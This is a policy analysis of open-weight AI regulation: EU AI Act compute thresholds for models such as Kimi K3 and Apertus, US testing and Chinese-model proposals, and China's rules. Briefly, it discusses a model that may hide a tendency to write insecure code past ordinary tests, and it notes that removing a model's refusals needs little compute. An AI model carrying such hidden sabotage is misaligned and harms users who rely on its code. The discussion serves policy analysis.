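Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence. If it uses all its parameters on every token, its training would pass 10^23 operations after about 0.6 trillion tokens, and almost all current models of its size are trained on more than that. It would need about 62 trillion tokens to reach 10^25, over three times as many as either Apertus model was trained on. Alibaba hasn't published the number of training tokens, and the operation count must also include post-training and the generation of any unpublished synthetic data. If Alibaba generated 100 answers and trained on the best ten, it would have to count the computing for all 100.

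Qwen3.8-27B is therefore probably a general-purpose model without systemic risk. Alibaba doesn't have to prepare the two sets of documentation or appoint a European representative for it. Alibaba must still publish a summary of the training content and have a copyright policy, even though the licence lets anyone use the model for any purpose.

Kimi K3 fails the licence test because Moonshot requires a separate agreement from hosting companies whose group revenue exceeds $20 million, a condition very close to the Commission's examples of unacceptable terms. Kimi K2's licence was closer to qualifying, since it only required large businesses to display the model's name.

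Even with a qualifying licence, K3 probably wouldn't have been exempt. About 104 billion of its parameters are active for each token, so its training would reach 10^25 operations after about 16 trillion tokens. The much smaller Apertus models had been trained on 15 trillion by 2025. Once K3 reached 10^25 operations, Moonshot would have to notify the Commission within two weeks and take on every duty in the table.

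Moonshot could argue that K3 poses no systemic risk because it doesn't match the most advanced models, but it would have to prove this. The same argument might appeal to any open-weight developer whose models are a few months behind the most advanced ones. Releasing the weights weakens the argument, because the developer can no longer monitor users or withdraw access as it could with a closed model.

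The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main pre-training run as further development of the same model, so K3.1 Pro would not count as a new one. The computing used for its extra post-training adds to K3's total, and Moonshot must keep the paperwork up to date.

### What compliance papers contain

The Swiss AI Initiative released Apertus 1.0 with transparency documents that follow the EU's template, Xu, Turki and colleagues report. Developers use the template to disclose the types and approximate amount of training data, the main public datasets, and whether they used licensed, user or synthetic data. For crawled websites, most developers must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. They must also explain how they handled copyright opt-outs and illegal content.

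A list of domains reveals little about a code model's training data. If a developer crawled GitHub, the summary would show "github.com" but not which of its millions of repositories the developer used, so programmers couldn't tell whether their code was included. If the developer used The Stack v2, naming it would reveal far more, because anyone can look up files in that dataset.

The Apertus 1.5 team goes well beyond the template by listing all of its training datasets. It also applies opt-outs to pages collected before the owner objected, which is one example of what a copyright policy can involve. If a website owner first objected to crawling in 2025, the team would also remove pages crawled in 2020.

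The larger Apertus 1.5 model has 70 billion parameters and trained on about 17 trillion tokens, which comes to

6 × 70 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 7.1 × 10^24 operations

before post-training. That is below the systemic-risk line, even with the 30% error that the Commission allows in such estimates. A legal analysis that Huxiu republished is therefore wrong to treat 70 billion parameters as the point at which an advanced Chinese model takes on the full duties. The law counts training operations, so a small model with a lot of training can cross the line before a larger one does.

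The use policy that people must accept before downloading Apertus from Hugging Face could affect whether the model qualifies for the exemption. The Commission permits reasonable security checks, but it treats collecting personal data in exchange for access much like charging money, unless the data is used only for the model's security. Whether Apertus qualifies may therefore depend on what the team records about its users and why.

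### American policy on open weights

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the US Commerce Department, recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict them. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time but didn't rule out future ones. It wanted the government to collect and evaluate evidence on the models' risks and be ready to act.

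The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more supportive of open models. It described them as valuable for innovation and for American influence abroad, and left developers to decide whether to publish their models. Neither document created legal duties for developers.

The Trump administration became more concerned about advanced models in 2026. In June, President Trump signed an executive order under which developers can voluntarily give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before release. On 4 August, the White House showed leading AI companies a framework for testing these models. The framework exempts American open-weight models and covers only closed American models with leading cybersecurity abilities, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported the same exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt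 lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026).

These details come from unnamed people, and nobody outside the process can check them. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Xinhua's sources added that open-weight models could face tests later if their abilities improved sharply. Developers can't plan for that without knowing the threshold. Stan reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview and that a coalition from the left and right wants the text published.

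If the reports are right, the exemption is misguided in one respect, because testing before release matters most when the developer can't withdraw the model afterwards. Amazon's Ergo was almost six months behind when it came out, and the best defence of the exemption is that American open-weight models are currently too far behind to add much danger. That is a reason to exempt weak models, whether open or closed, rather than open models in general. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese and fall outside the framework, so American evaluators generally test them only after anyone can download them.

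The White House's August 2026 technology strategy names 15 critical areas but never mentions open weights (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). The omission may be only weak evidence that the government's enthusiasm for open models has faded, because the strategy describes its lists as incomplete.

Congress is considering stronger measures. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported in December that three proposals would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before an advanced model is released. None of the three is law. For open weights, when the government can act matters more than how strong its power is, because an order issued after publication can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

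### The dispute over Chinese models

The launch of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived proposals to limit American use of Chinese models. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) cites an Axios report that officials were considering regulatory pressure, limits on government purchases and security warnings. In 2025, the Commerce Department had also considered adding Chinese AI companies to its Entity List. The list mainly restricts what Americans may supply to a company, so listing Moonshot would affect a cloud company doing business with it more than a programmer who downloads its models.

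Hess (2026) reports in *US still pinning down AI approach* that in late August the White House was still considering a ban on Chinese open models, despite objections from Nvidia and other technology companies. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had not put the models' developers on the Entity List.

In November, Reuters reported a milder plan that would make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The plan was meant to discourage use of the models without imposing new restrictions. Three unnamed sources said that the Treasury and the White House's science office had discussed it, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), but it was unclear whether it had much support.

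Disclosure would be difficult for code models because companies build new products on them. The makers of Cursor, a popular coding tool, based their Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, a Chinese model. A bank whose programmers use Composer might not think of it as Chinese AI, and it's unclear from the reported plan whether the bank would have to disclose it. The US government might also have something to disclose, since Reuters found in September that a federal website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

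| American measure | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| NTIA recommendation, July 2024 | Advice from the previous administration | Published report |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Policy without duties for developers | Published plan |
| Testing before release, June 2026 | Executive order; participation is voluntary | Published order |
| Exemption for American open weights, August 2026 | Part of the finalised framework, according to reports | Unnamed sources; text unpublished |
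| Restrictions on Chinese models, July and August 2026 | Considered | Press reports, partly from unnamed sources |
| Disclosure of Chinese models, November 2026 | Considered | Three unnamed sources |

Two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, want the government to do more about Chinese open-weight models. In a report of 20 November, their committees, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee, found that American companies already use these models widely, but that much of this use is hard to track. Their recommendations, which are not law, are to build an American alternative, find out which models organisations run, share information about threats and punish illicit copying of American models.

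The chairmen compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and which later cost billions of dollars to remove. The comparison is weaker for a company that sends requests to an open-weight model through a standard API, because it can often switch models by changing a few settings, whereas a carrier has to replace equipment on its towers. A company that has retrained Kimi and built a product around it would find switching much harder.

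The chairmen make a stronger argument when they warn that ordinary tests may miss security problems in a model. Running Kimi on American servers stops Moonshot from seeing the code, but it wouldn't remove any hidden tendency to write insecure programs. An American open-weight model with secret training data could have the same problem, although the chairmen would presumably trust its developer more.

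Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* that EU agencies are evaluating Chinese open-weight models on secure infrastructure. He cautions that local use still requires testing, access controls and oversight.

### China's own position

China officially encourages open releases. In its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, the State Council, the country's cabinet, called for a thriving open-source ecosystem and encouraged universities to count open-source contributions towards students' credits and teachers' achievements.

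China's main rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. Providers must use lawful training data and respect intellectual property. If their services could influence public opinion, they must also complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering such a service. They therefore clearly cover Moonshot's chat app, but not the publication of weights, at least on its own.

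That freedom may not last, because today's flow of Chinese weights depends partly on the Chinese government's continued approval. The analysis on Huxiu warns that Chinese developers who commit to the European market could run into Chinese limits on exporting frontier weights. It presents this as a possibility, not an existing ban. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) suggests in its headline that China already has the means to hold back a dangerous model.

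The American chairmen describe open releases as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, backed by state policy and money. Chinese officials publicly encourage open releases, which gives some support to the claim that the strategy is deliberate. But companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to publish weights, as Meta and Mistral do. Moonshot now charges large hosts, but this doesn't show that the state planned it.

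Chinese state media reject the American concerns. In *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, published in the state newspaper *Global Times*, Zhang (2026) quotes Chinese experts who attribute the proposals to American fear of losing technological dominance and predict that restrictions would backfire. Because the newspaper is state-run, the article is better evidence of the government's message than of what restrictions would do.

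### Where rules can take hold

Governments have most influence over developers before release, when the developer still has the only copy and they can require tests, documents or a delay. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and restrict access to them, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025, such as StarCoder2, have until August 2027 to comply.

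These powers are weaker against developers outside the EU. A fine matters to Alibaba, which does business in Europe, but would be hard to collect from a foreign laboratory with no European office or customers. The exemption for open-source models also removes the duty to appoint a representative, so the Commission may have nobody in the EU to contact.

Governments can regulate hosting companies more easily than people who run models themselves, because the companies have offices and paying customers. This matters most for the largest models, which few people can run themselves. A licence can also make a host easier to regulate. A large cloud company needs a contract with Moonshot to sell K3, and a government could forbid that contract or the payments under it. Hosting DeepSeek V4-Pro under the MIT licence requires no contract with DeepSeek, so a government would have to regulate the hosting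 itself.

Business users respond to purchasing rules and disclosure requirements because they want to keep their customers. Airbnb told Reuters that it uses a limited number of Chinese models and runs them through American providers. A disclosure rule would not affect a criminal who runs the same model at home.

In the EU, someone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the operations used to train the original model. If K3's total is unknown and the model has systemic risk, the limit would be about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or around 5 trillion tokens of further training. A small firm that retrains K3 to write better Java would stay far below that limit.

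Unfortunately, someone who removes K3's refusals would also fall outside the Commission's rough test, because removing them takes very little computing. The wording about systemic risk could still cover that person. The Commission chose the test to find large changes in ability, but removing a safeguard can make a model more dangerous without making it more capable.

Hardly any rule affects copies that people have already downloaded, even if the Commission orders the provider to recall the model. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, writes that an American ban on Chinese models would be nearly impossible to enforce against downloaded weights. Such a ban could still change which models law-abiding companies use. By contrast, when the American government imposed export controls on Anthropic's leading models in June 2026, Fable 5 briefly went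 offline worldwide, according to the analysis on Huxiu.

### Arguments over restricting release

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued that some future models would be too dangerous to publish, and that developers could achieve many of the benefits of open release in other ways, such as giving researchers supervised access. The argument is strongest for a model that could attack networks without expert help. Supervised access doesn't help a company that can't send its code to anyone, so the argument is weaker where the benefits depend on private use.

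Moolenaar is concerned about dependence on China as well as safety. He welcomed the disclosure plan and told Reuters that risks remain even when American companies run Chinese models on their own infrastructure. Searchable training data would help investigators find hidden flaws more than a label naming the country of origin would. To depend less on China, Americans need a competitive alternative, which the chairmen also recommend.

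More than 30 companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, warned in a July 2026 open letter that restricting open weights would leave AI in too few hands, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules*. Both companies profit when customers run open models, Nvidia by selling chips and Microsoft by renting out computers. French President Emmanuel Macron, who doesn't share that interest, raised a similar concern at the G7 summit in June, warning that Europeans and the AI companies themselves would suffer if the United States could switch off access overnight. Closed models are safer to release because access to them can be controlled, but that control also leaves foreign customers dependent on another government.

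The safety argument and the argument about China support different rules. If the danger is what a model can do, governments should test the strongest open-weight models before release, wherever the developer is based, because an attacker could use a dangerous American model as easily as a Chinese one. The reported American approach instead exempts American open-weight models from testing and discourages Chinese ones after anyone can download them.
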